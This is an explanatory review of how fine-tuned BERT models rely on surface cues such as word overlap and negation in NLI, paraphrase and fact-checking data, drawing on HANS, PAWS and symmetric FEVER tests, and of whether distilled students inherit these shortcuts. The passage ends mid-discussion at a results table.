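# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned BERT models and its transfer to distilled students

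## Background: BERT, natural language inference and distillation

BERT is a neural network for processing text, introduced by researchers at Google in 2018. Developers train this general-purpose model further on labelled examples of a particular task, and the resulting classifier usually scores well on that task's benchmark. Part of the score can come from shortcuts, which are rules based on surface cues such as how many words two sentences share. These rules predict the right answer in the benchmark's data but fail elsewhere. Researchers often call this reliance on cues "bias", which in this context does not mean social prejudice.

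BERT is also too large for some phones and busy servers, so developers often replace it with a smaller model trained to imitate it. In this process, called knowledge distillation, the large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. A student may rely on shortcuts because it learned them from its teacher, because it learned them from the same data as the teacher, or because distillation strengthened them. Most of the experiments on this question date from 2018 to 2024, but small distilled models are still in ordinary use. For example, *Annotate Rhetorical Relations with INCEpTION* (2025) fine-tunes one of them, DistilBERT, to classify how the parts of a text relate to each other.

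### Natural language inference

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a hypothesis. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators an example of each label for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment because it must be true. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because it might be true, but the premise mentions neither the dogs' age nor a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because dogs that are running cannot be sitting.

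The contradiction label applies only if we assume that both sentences describe the same event. Without that assumption, hardly any two sentences would contradict each other. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" could both be true of different boats. Bowman and colleagues largely avoided the problem by tying both sentences to a single photograph.

The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) has 550,152 training pairs. The premises are captions that crowdworkers on an earlier project wrote for Flickr photos. For SNLI, about 2,500 crowdworkers read these captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Because workers wrote each sentence to fit a given label, the dataset was easy to balance across the three labels. But workers who write many false captions may fall back on the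 same wording, and a model can learn such patterns more easily than it can learn inference.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) argues that photo captions are too narrow because they describe visible scenes and rarely involve time, belief or possibility. The paper's Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) draws its premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, telephone conversations and travel guides. The 392,702 training pairs and the "matched" test set cover five of these genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five. The collection method was almost the same as SNLI's, with annotators reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label.

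In both datasets, four additional annotators labelled each test pair, and the majority label was treated as correct. Individual labels agreed with the majority about 89 percent of the time. A program that always predicts the most frequent label is right 34 percent of the time on SNLI and about 36 percent on MNLI. Both datasets are still in use. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, uses them to evaluate large language models.

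### What BERT learns before and during fine-tuning

BERT is trained in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, without human labels. They selected 15 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also gave the model pairs of passages and trained it to tell whether the second followed the first or came from elsewhere in the corpus. Neither task involves the labels entailment, neutral or contradiction, so pre-training alone leaves BERT unable to answer NLI questions.

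Fine-tuning turns BERT into a classifier for natural language inference. The developer joins the premise and hypothesis into a single sequence, with a marker at the front and another between the two sentences. The network turns each token into a vector, and the vector for the front marker represents the whole pair. A new classification layer converts this vector into three scores. In BERT-base, the 110-million-parameter version, the vector has 768 numbers, so the new layer has only 2,304 weights. Training adjusts every parameter in the network, not just those in the new layer, to reduce the error on the labels, typically in three passes over the data.

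If a fine-tuned model relies on word overlap to predict "entailment", it may have learned to represent overlap during pre-training, but it can only have learned to associate overlap with that label from the labelled data.

Devlin and colleagues reported 84.6 percent accuracy for BERT-base on the matched MNLI test set and 83.4 percent on the mismatched one. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 86.7 and 85.9 percent.

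### Shortcuts, artifacts and two kinds of test

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label from a cue. It works on the training distribution but fails when the cue no longer indicates the correct label. Researchers call shortcuts that can be put into words heuristics. A well-known heuristic for NLI is "if every hypothesis word is in the premise, answer entailment". It gives the right label for the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "Two dogs are running". It gives the wrong label for the premise "The dogs near the children are running" and the hypothesis "The children are running", because the children may not be running. A minority example is a training example like the second one, on which the shortcut gives the wrong label.

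Shortcuts rely on patterns in the data. One source of such patterns is a dataset artifact, a regularity left by the way the dataset was made. MNLI's instructions could have produced one, because an annotator asked for a sentence that is definitely incorrect can simply negate the premise. Williams and colleagues print six randomly chosen pairs from their corpus, and both of the contradictions contain a negation ("didn't" in one, "no one" and "wasn't" in the other). One of the three neutral pairs also contains a negation, and six pairs are too few to establish a pattern in a corpus of 433,000. But if negation were more common in contradictions across the whole corpus, a model could gain accuracy by looking for negation and ignoring the premise.

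Ordinary testing would not expose such a model. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* that a benchmark's training, development and test sets normally come from the same distribution, so a rule that is spurious but common in the training data also works on the test set. Researchers therefore compare in-distribution accuracy, measured on data like the training data, with out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data that is usually built so that the shortcut fails. For NLI, the usual choice is HANS, a set of template sentences designed to defeat overlap and syntactic heuristics. The accuracy gap is in-distribution accuracy minus out-of-distribution accuracy.

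MNLI's mismatched test set is a weak out-of-distribution test for detecting shortcuts. Its premises differ in topic and style from the training premises, but people wrote the hypotheses by the same procedure. Any artifact of that procedure probably survives the change of genre, so the fact that BERT-base scores only 1.2 points lower on the mismatched set than on the matched set is poor evidence that it avoids shortcuts.

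### The distillation loss

A classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each label, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, add a temperature T to this function. The probability of label i, with logit z_i, is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose that a teacher gives the logits 4, 1 and 0 to entailment, neutral and contradiction:

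| Temperature | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

(The first row adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The higher temperature keeps the labels in the same order but gives more probability to the two less likely ones. The teacher's probabilities are called soft labels, whereas the annotators' label is "hard", with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest.

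The student then trains on a weighted sum of two errors, which *KDExplainer* (2021) gives in nearly this form:

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, q) + λ · T² · KL(p^T ‖ q^T).

Here y is the correct label, q is the student's probabilities at temperature 1, and p^T and q^T are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. The first term, the cross-entropy, is the negative log of the probability the student gives the correct label. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i), which is zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. The weight λ sets how closely the student follows the teacher rather than the annotators' labels. The factor T² comes from Hinton and colleagues, who noticed that the gradients of the soft-label term shrink roughly as 1/T². Without it, raising the temperature would also reduce the teacher's influence.

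The settings vary considerably. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by weighting the true labels much less than the soft ones, and Du and colleagues fix λ at 0.9. The temperature seems to matter less for BERT models than one might expect. Turc, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Well-Read Students Learn Better*, saw no notable gain from tuning it and left it at 1.

Soft labels can give a student information that its own training examples lack. Hinton and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits by removing every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers corrected its tendency to predict "3" too rarely. It had learned about the digit from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. An NLI teacher has only three labels, so each soft label can carry less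 of this information. Still, the experiment shows that a teacher's probabilities alone can pass on part of how it generalises, which could include its use of shortcuts.

Distilled students rarely match their teachers exactly. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared teachers and students example by example on image and text tasks, including MNLI. In most of their text experiments, students were even more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident, although some pairs with different architectures did not follow this pattern. This does not show that students rely more on shortcuts, but it does mean we cannot assume that a student's behaviour is a weaker version of its teacher's.

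### Task-agnostic and task-specific distillation

*MiniLM* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between task-agnostic and task-specific distillation. In task-agnostic distillation, the student imitates the pre-trained teacher, and the developer then fine-tunes the student on the task's labels, as with BERT itself. In task-specific distillation, the developer first fine-tunes the teacher on the task, and the student imitates the teacher's outputs on that task.

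DistilBERT is an example of the first kind. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, built a student with half of BERT-base's layers and initialised it with every second layer of the teacher. They trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for masked words, to predict the masked words themselves, and to align its hidden vectors with the teacher's. The soft labels are probabilities over BERT's vocabulary, not over entailment, neutral and contradiction. MiniLM uses no soft labels. Its student is trained to reproduce the self-attention of the teacher's last layer, which is how strongly each token draws on every other token, and a similar set of relations between that layer's value vectors.

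Only task-specific distillation exposes the student to a teacher's task biases. A teacher not trained on NLI labels cannot have learned to predict entailment from word overlap, so it cannot pass that rule on to the student. It might still pass on representations that make overlap easy to detect, but the student would have to learn the link between overlap and entailment from the data during its own fine-tuning.

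A fine-tuned teacher can pass the shortcut to the student directly through its soft labels. If the teacher relies on the overlap in the earlier pair about dogs and children, whose correct label is neutral, it might return logits of 4 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. At temperature 1 and with λ at 0.9, the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the weighted average of the annotators' label and the teacher's soft label, which is 0.84 for entailment, 0.14 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. Training on the annotators' label alone would instead push the student towards a probability of 1 for neutral. The harm depends on the teacher getting such examples wrong, and a teacher fine-tuned on the same examples may have memorised many of the correct answers.

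A model's name does not always show how it was distilled. Sanh and colleagues also tested a version of DistilBERT that was distilled a second time, from a BERT already fine-tuned for question answering, and it scored slightly higher than a DistilBERT that was only fine-tuned. *TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) uses both rounds as standard. The student is first trained to match the internal states of a BERT that has not been fine-tuned. Then, on a task dataset expanded with automatically altered sentences, it is trained to match the internal states of a fine-tuned BERT and finally that model's predictions. Developers use the task-specific round because it improves accuracy. Without it, the accuracy of the four-layer TinyBERT on matched MNLI fell from 82.8 to 80.6 percent.

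### The student models

Measuring what the teacher contributes requires a control model with the same size and pre-training as the student, fine-tuned on the labels alone. Turc and colleagues released 24 small BERTs, pre-trained without a teacher, that can serve as such controls. In their in-distribution comparison, a six-layer model scored 81.8 percent on matched MNLI after plain fine-tuning and 82.8 percent after distillation from a fine-tuned BERT-base.

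These are the main students in the experiments on shortcuts. Width is the length of the vector that represents each token.

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Teacher in pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 768 | 66 | BERT-base |
| MiniLM (six-layer version) | 6 | 768 | 66 | BERT-base |
| DistilRoBERTa | 6 | 768 | about 82 | RoBERTa-base |
| TinyBERT, four layers | 4 | 312 | 14.5 | BERT-base |
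| TinyBERT, six layers | 6 | 768 | 67 | BERT-base |
| BERT-Medium | 8 | 512 | 41.7 | none |
| BERT-Small | 4 | 512 | 29.1 | none |
| BERT-Mini | 4 | 256 | 11.3 | none |
| BERT-Tiny | 2 | 128 | 4.4 | none |

DistilRoBERTa applies the DistilBERT recipe to RoBERTa, a version of BERT that was pre-trained for longer and more carefully. It has more parameters than DistilBERT mainly because RoBERTa's vocabulary is larger.

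Papers use the name "TinyBERT" for two different things. It properly refers to the distilled models of Jiao and colleagues, which have 14.5 or 67 million parameters. Some papers also use it for the 4.4-million-parameter BERT that Turc and colleagues call Tiny, which was pre-trained without a teacher and may never have had one. Jiao and colleagues use a similar name, "BERT-Tiny", for a third model, an undistilled network that has 14.5 million parameters, like their smaller TinyBERT. The parameter count distinguishes Turc and colleagues' Tiny from the TinyBERT models, but telling the two 14.5-million-parameter models apart requires checking whether there was a teacher. A result for the 4.4-million-parameter model, fine-tuned on labels alone, is evidence about the effects of small size and training data, but it cannot show that a shortcut passed from teacher to student.

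## The case that fine-tuned BERT relies on surface cues

BERT-base labels about 84 percent of MNLI's test pairs correctly. Some researchers doubt that this reflects an understanding of inference. They point out that the test pairs share the training pairs' artifacts, so a model that learned a cue instead of the task would score just as well. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) concludes that such a test overestimates the models.

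This argument needs evidence that the cues exist and that BERT uses them. Classifiers that can predict the label without the premise show that the cues exist. Showing that BERT uses them requires test sets in which the cue predicts the wrong label.

### Classifiers that never see the premise

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences. A program that reads only the hypothesis should therefore do little better than one that always gives the most frequent label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this with fastText, a simple classifier that looks at which words and pairs of adjacent words a text contains. At about the same time, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets with InferSent, a neural network that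 reads the words in order. Both classifiers did far better than the most frequent label (all figures are percentages):

| Dataset | Most frequent label | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Neither classifier loses more than 1.6 points between the matched and mismatched sets, so the artifacts survive a change of genre. Researchers still use this kind of baseline. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one with ELECTRA, a pre-trained model similar to BERT.

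To find the words that give the label away, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ].

The value is zero when the word and the label are independent and rises as the word becomes more typical of the label. The researchers added 100 to each raw count so that rare words would not dominate the ranking.

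Entailed hypotheses tend to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and vague quantities such as "some" and "at least". Neutral ones add details that the premise leaves open, with words such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", as well as "sleeping", since someone who is asleep is not doing what the caption describes. "Cat" is another sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

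Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example in SNLI's instructions primed annotators to adopt some of these habits. The example, about two dogs running through a field, has "animals" and "outdoors" in its entailed hypothesis and a purpose clause, "to catch a stick", in its neutral one.

Some words in SNLI's hypotheses are almost conclusive evidence of the label. Poliak and colleagues found that "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and that 88 percent of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions. But no single word is common enough to explain an accuracy of 67 percent, so the classifiers must combine many small cues, including length. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Annotators seem to have produced many entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8 percent of entailed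 hypotheses contain only words from their premise, against 0.2 percent of the others.

Not every NLI dataset has this problem. On four of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets, the hypothesis-only classifier did no better than always predicting the most frequent label. Its largest relative gains over that baseline were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a given label.

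A hypothesis-only classifier can also succeed for reasons other than annotators' habits. One dataset contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which a classifier can label using general knowledge about experts. Its accuracy on that dataset was 86.6 percent, compared with 65.4 percent for always predicting the most frequent label. In another dataset, which software generated by substituting words, the false hypotheses were often ungrammatical, and the classifier seems to have used this as a cue.

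### Easy and hard test pairs

These results show that a model could exploit the hypothesis, but not that BERT does. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an "easy" subset, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a "hard" subset containing the remaining pairs. They then tested three pre-BERT neural networks trained on complete pairs. The best of them, DIIN, scored 93.4 percent on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. On matched MNLI, it scored 87.6 and 64.1 percent.

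In *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) later measured BERT's accuracy on the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 90.3 percent on the whole SNLI test set and 79.7 percent on the hard pairs. On MNLI, the figures were 83.8 and 76.1 percent.

BERT therefore does worse when the hypothesis is misleading, but it must also be using the premise. A model that used exactly the same cues as fastText would get every hard pair wrong, because the hard pairs are the ones fastText got wrong. BERT gets more than three-quarters of them right.

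The size of the drop is also difficult to interpret. Hard pairs may require more difficult inferences as well as lack a helpful cue, and some helpful cues are part of the inference itself, as when "animal" in the hypothesis follows from "dog" in the premise. The hard pairs also contain artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues explain that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a cue for those labels. Rajič and colleagues add that the hard subset includes many pairs that BERT classifies easily. A clearer test would start from a particular heuristic and include pairs on which that heuristic must fail.

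### How HANS works

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a test and called it HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It targets three heuristics, all of which predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses material from the premise:

| Heuristic | A premise entails... | Example of a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
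| Subsequence | any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

The heuristics are nested because every constituent of the premise is a subsequence, meaning an unbroken string of its words, and every subsequence consists only of words from the premise. The researchers kept the test cases separate, so the lexical overlap examples contain no subsequences and the subsequence examples contain no constituents.

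McCoy and colleagues had reason to expect models to learn these rules from MNLI. In its training set, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it, a ratio of about eight to one. For the other two heuristics, the ratio is about seventeen to one. Even the 261 pairs may teach a model little about word order. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly by learning another shortcut, that a negation found only in the premise means contradiction.

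HANS consists of 30 templates with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each heuristic gives the right answer on pairs from five templates and the wrong answer on pairs from another five. One subsequence template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". For example, it produces "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Another template produces "Happy professors mentioned the lawyer" and "Professors mentioned the lawyer", where the hypothesis does follow.

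The researchers also chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, because a model could reject an implausible hypothesis, such as "The book read the student", without looking at the premise. Where an example depends on a verb taking a certain construction, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each relevant construction. A model trained on MNLI has therefore seen "believed" followed sometimes by a clause and sometimes by a simple object.

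HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction are often hard to tell apart in its sentences. A prediction of neutral or contradiction from a model trained on MNLI counts as non-entailment.

### BERT's results on HANS

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, where it reached 84 percent accuracy, and then tested it on HANS. The table gives its accuracy on HANS in percent and the number of MNLI training pairs for and against each heuristic. The counts for a broader heuristic include those for the narrower ones.

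| Heuristic | MNLI pairs supporting it | MNLI pairs contradicting it | BERT, entailment correct | BERT, non-entailment correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98 | 16 |

A single overall score hides this pattern. Entailment is the correct label for 15,000 of the 30,000 pairs, so a program that always answers "entailment" scores 100 percent on one half, zero on the other, and 50 percent overall. Random guessing also scores about 50 percent overall, but with about 50 percent on each half. In the table, BERT averages about 97 percent on entailment and 12 percent on non-entailment, or 55 percent overall. This split is far closer to always answering "entailment" than to guessing. Rajič and colleagues obtained a similar overall average of 52.2 percent over five runs, although scores on the non-entailment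 half can vary considerably between runs.

BERT's accuracy varied by template. It got every pair wrong when the subject and object changed places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It was right on 6 percent of pairs like "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". It did better with sentences like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", from which it does not follow that the lawyer saw the banker (22 percent), and with clauses introduced by words such as "if" and "unless" (about 50 percent). A model that always applied the heuristics would score zero on all of these, so BERT has learned at least some of the exceptions.

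### From failing HANS to using a heuristic

McCoy and colleagues claim only that BERT behaves as if it had adopted the heuristics. A low score on HANS alone does not show which rule a model follows. General confusion is a poor alternative explanation because it should produce errors in both directions, whereas BERT almost always errs by predicting entailment.

It is harder to rule out that BERT simply answers "entailment" by default when sentences are short and unfamiliar. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, and the dataset has no similar sentences with low overlap for comparison. HANS results therefore cannot show whether BERT is responding to the overlap or to the style of the sentences.

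Changing the overlap in ordinary MNLI pairs is a more direct test. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Naik and others (2018) that added "and true is true" to the hypotheses, which reduces the overlap without changing the correct label. The results also pointed to a lexical overlap heuristic, but the experiment used models older than BERT.

HANS results also cannot show exactly which rule BERT learned. Because the heuristics are nested, a wrong answer to a constituent example is consistent with all three. If BERT applied the lexical overlap heuristic consistently, it would fail equally on every type, but it did worse on subsequences than on constituents. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence examples may be harder, or that BERT follows a broad heuristic but makes exceptions for certain constructions.

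Another reason to doubt that BERT learned the strict rule is that the 2,419 pairs that support or contradict the lexical overlap heuristic make up only 0.6 percent of MNLI's training set. BERT may instead have learned a looser association, in which entailment is more likely when a larger share of words is repeated. This association would help on many more training pairs and would produce the same errors on HANS.

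The results therefore support only the claim that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI usually predicts entailment when a hypothesis repeats the words of its premise, even if the word order makes that prediction wrong. They do not show that word overlap accounts for the model's 84 percent accuracy on MNLI. A model must distinguish neutral hypotheses from contradictions to score well on MNLI, and the heuristics do not make that distinction.

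### Are the templates a fair test?

One objection is that HANS uses sentences people rarely write. Sentences such as "The senators paid in the office danced" confuse even people, because "paid" at first looks like the main verb. A model might fail on such sentences because they are strange, without relying on any shortcut.

The human results give this objection some support. When McCoy and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label a sample of HANS, the crowdworkers were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for crowdworkers on MNLI in another study. The 76 percent may overstate the average crowdworker's accuracy, since the researchers discarded 105 of the 200 participants for missing at least one simple control question. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97 percent, so the labels are sound, but reading the sentences correctly takes care.

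Difficulty does not explain the direction of BERT's errors, though. BERT's accuracy fell from about 97 percent on the entailment pairs to 12 percent on the non-entailment pairs, whereas the crowdworkers scored 75 and 77 percent. BERT also failed on ordinary sentences, predicting that "The doctor saw the lawyer" entails "The lawyer saw the doctor".

The combination is unfamiliar in that case because MNLI rarely pairs a sentence with a rearrangement of its own words that does not follow from it. This is closer to the critics' own explanation than to an objection, since a shortcut survives training when few training examples contradict it. In the same paper, BERT scored almost perfectly on HANS after the researchers added similar examples to its training data.

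McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on sentences from another research group, which use comparisons and a different vocabulary. In one pair, the premise is that a cat is not more nasty than a dog, and the hypothesis swaps the animals. BERT classified all the entailment pairs correctly but only 28 percent of the short non-entailment pairs and 26 percent of the long ones. So the failure is not limited to HANS's templates. But these sentences are also artificial, and many are implausible, so they do not fully address the complaint about naturalness, and a test for paraphrases addresses it better.

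### Paraphrases with the same words

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) examines models that decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training data for this task is Quora Question Pairs, a set of about 400,000 question pairs. Only about 1,000 of them contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80 percent of those are paraphrases. As with MNLI, a model that treats shared words as a sign of a match will rarely be wrong.

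The researchers made new pairs from real Quora questions by swapping words of the same type, such as two adjectives or two place names. A language model filtered out unnatural results. People then corrected or rejected the remaining sentences, and five others judged whether the two questions in each pair were paraphrases. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed. A typical pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

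BERT-base trained on the Quora data scored 90.5 percent on the ordinary test set and 33.5 percent on the new pairs. About 31 percent of the new pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have scored almost the same. BERT is thus about as insensitive to word order here as it is on HANS. The sentences here started out as real questions, and people had checked them. After also training on about 12,000 of the new pairs, BERT scored 85.0 percent on the new pairs and still 90.5 percent on the ordinary test set.

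Like HANS, PAWS has the weakness that all its pairs have high word overlap, so BERT's errors on it could come from a general tendency to predict "paraphrase". But that tendency would have lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs, where it did well. BERT seems to predict "paraphrase" mainly when the words match.

### Claims without their evidence

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset structured like NLI, with evidence from Wikipedia as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis. The evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Annotators produced many of the false claims by altering true ones. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that BERT labeled 61.7 percent of claims correctly from the claim alone, whereas always giving the same answer would be correct for 33.3 percent.

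Many of the false claims could be identified by their negative phrases. When a claim contained "did not", the label was "refutes" 83 percent of the time in the training set and 90 percent of the time in the development set. The cue therefore works just as well on data meant to test the model, as the critics' argument requires.

A claim-only model might instead be using facts about the world, since BERT's pre-training text includes Wikipedia. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained InferSent on the claims twice, once with word vectors learned from a large body of text and once with random vectors, which contain no such facts. Accuracy fell only from 57.3 to 54.1 percent with the random vectors, so most of the signal must come from the claims themselves.

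They then built a test set in which the claim alone doesn't predict the label. For example, one original pair has the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" and evidence that he joined Plato's Academy there, so its label is "supports". The researchers wrote a second "supports" pair with the opposite facts, in which the claim is "Aristotle did not visit Athens" and the evidence says he never went. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs gives two more, both labelled "refutes". Each claim then appears once with each label, so no phrase in it can predict the answer. Doing this for 239 original pairs produced a symmetric test set of 956 pairs.

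BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 percent on FEVER's "supports" and "refutes" pairs to 58.3 percent on the symmetric set, where random guessing scores 50 percent. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports a similar fall over repeated runs of BERT-base, from 85.6 to 55.1 percent.

Give-away phrases may not explain all of this drop. Much of the new evidence is false in the real world, so a model may answer wrongly because it relies on facts it learned in pre-training. It would still be neglecting the evidence, but not because of an artifact of FEVER. Models do make some use of the evidence on ordinary FEVER pairs. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa's accuracy over all three labels rose from 61.5 percent with the claim alone to 88.9 percent with the evidence added.

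### Arguments and the word "not"

Niven and Kao (2019) make the most sweeping claim about BERT's shortcuts in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. They studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and must choose the assumption that connects them. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google." The correct assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

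BERT-large reached 77 percent in the best of 20 runs, only three points below people without training in the task. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the examples require knowledge about the world that is not in the text. They looked for words that occur in only one of the two assumptions BERT had to choose between. "Not" occurred in only one assumption in 64 percent of all examples, and choosing that assumption was right in 61 percent of those cases. In the test set alone, it was right only 52 percent of the time, so BERT's score there must also depend on other cues.

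When the researchers removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the assumptions, BERT still reached 71 percent in its best run, although it no longer had an argument to complete. Adding back only the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding back only the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add both gains to the 71 percent and conclude that cues explain the whole 77 percent. This arithmetic is weak because it uses the best of 20 runs in each condition, while the median fell from 67.5 percent with the assumptions alone to 57.4 with the reason added and 50.3 with the claim added.

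Their second test is much more convincing. For each example, they added a copy with the claim negated, so that the other assumption became correct. For instance, when the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A model that uses only the assumptions will choose the same one both times and be right exactly once. On this balanced test set, BERT trained on the original examples scored 53 percent in its best run, with a median of 50.5.

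Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The result is hard to interpret any other way for their dataset, but it does not carry over directly to natural language inference. Their dataset gave BERT only 1,210 training examples, and MNLI has more than 300 times as many. On MNLI's hard pairs, where the cues in the hypothesis point to the wrong label, BERT is still right about 76 percent of the time.

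## The case that the data and the fine-tuning are at fault

HANS shows that fine-tuned BERT usually predicts entailment when a hypothesis repeats the premise's words, but not why. BERT might be unable to represent the difference between "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", or it might represent the difference well enough but never have learned that it matters for inference. Several researchers, including some of HANS's creators, favour the second explanation and mostly blame MNLI and the usual way of fine-tuning on it.

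Those who blame the data and the fine-tuning argue that a model gains little in training by learning the correct rule. The lexical overlap heuristic gives the wrong label for only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. One of them has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". A model that got all 261 wrong and everything else right would still have a training accuracy of 99.93 percent. Whether a model learns the shortcut or the correct rule may therefore depend on how much it learns from a few rare examples, on the random seed, on the length of fine-tuning and on pre-training.

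### Adding the missing examples

If the data are at fault, changing only the data should fix the problem. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from HANS's thirty templates, equal to about 8 percent of MNLI, and added them to the training set. BERT then scored about 100 percent on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI's test set was 84.4 percent, compared with 84.1 percent without the new pairs. An older model that ignores word order, trained on the same data, labelled only 26 percent of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs correctly, so a model's architecture can be the obstacle, though BERT's evidently is not.

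BERT could have passed this test by memorising the templates. The researchers therefore retrained it five times, each time leaving out six of the thirty templates and testing on those six. On the fifteen templates where the correct answer is non-entailment, BERT averaged 56 percent on templates it had not seen, compared with 12 percent after training on MNLI alone. The results for individual constructions varied widely (accuracy in percent):

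| Withheld construction | Example | Correct label | MNLI only | MNLI and other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | "The senators mentioned the artist", so "The artist mentioned the senators" | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| "Probably" | "Probably the artists saw the authors", so "The artists saw the authors" | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| "Certainly" | "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager", so "The lawyers advised the manager" | Entailment | 100 | 96 |
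| "Unless" | "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", so "The senators ran" | Non-entailment | 50 | 100 |
| "Because" | "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", so "The banker ran" | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| Passive | "The authors were supported by the tourists", so "The tourists supported the authors" | Entailment | 100 | 0 |

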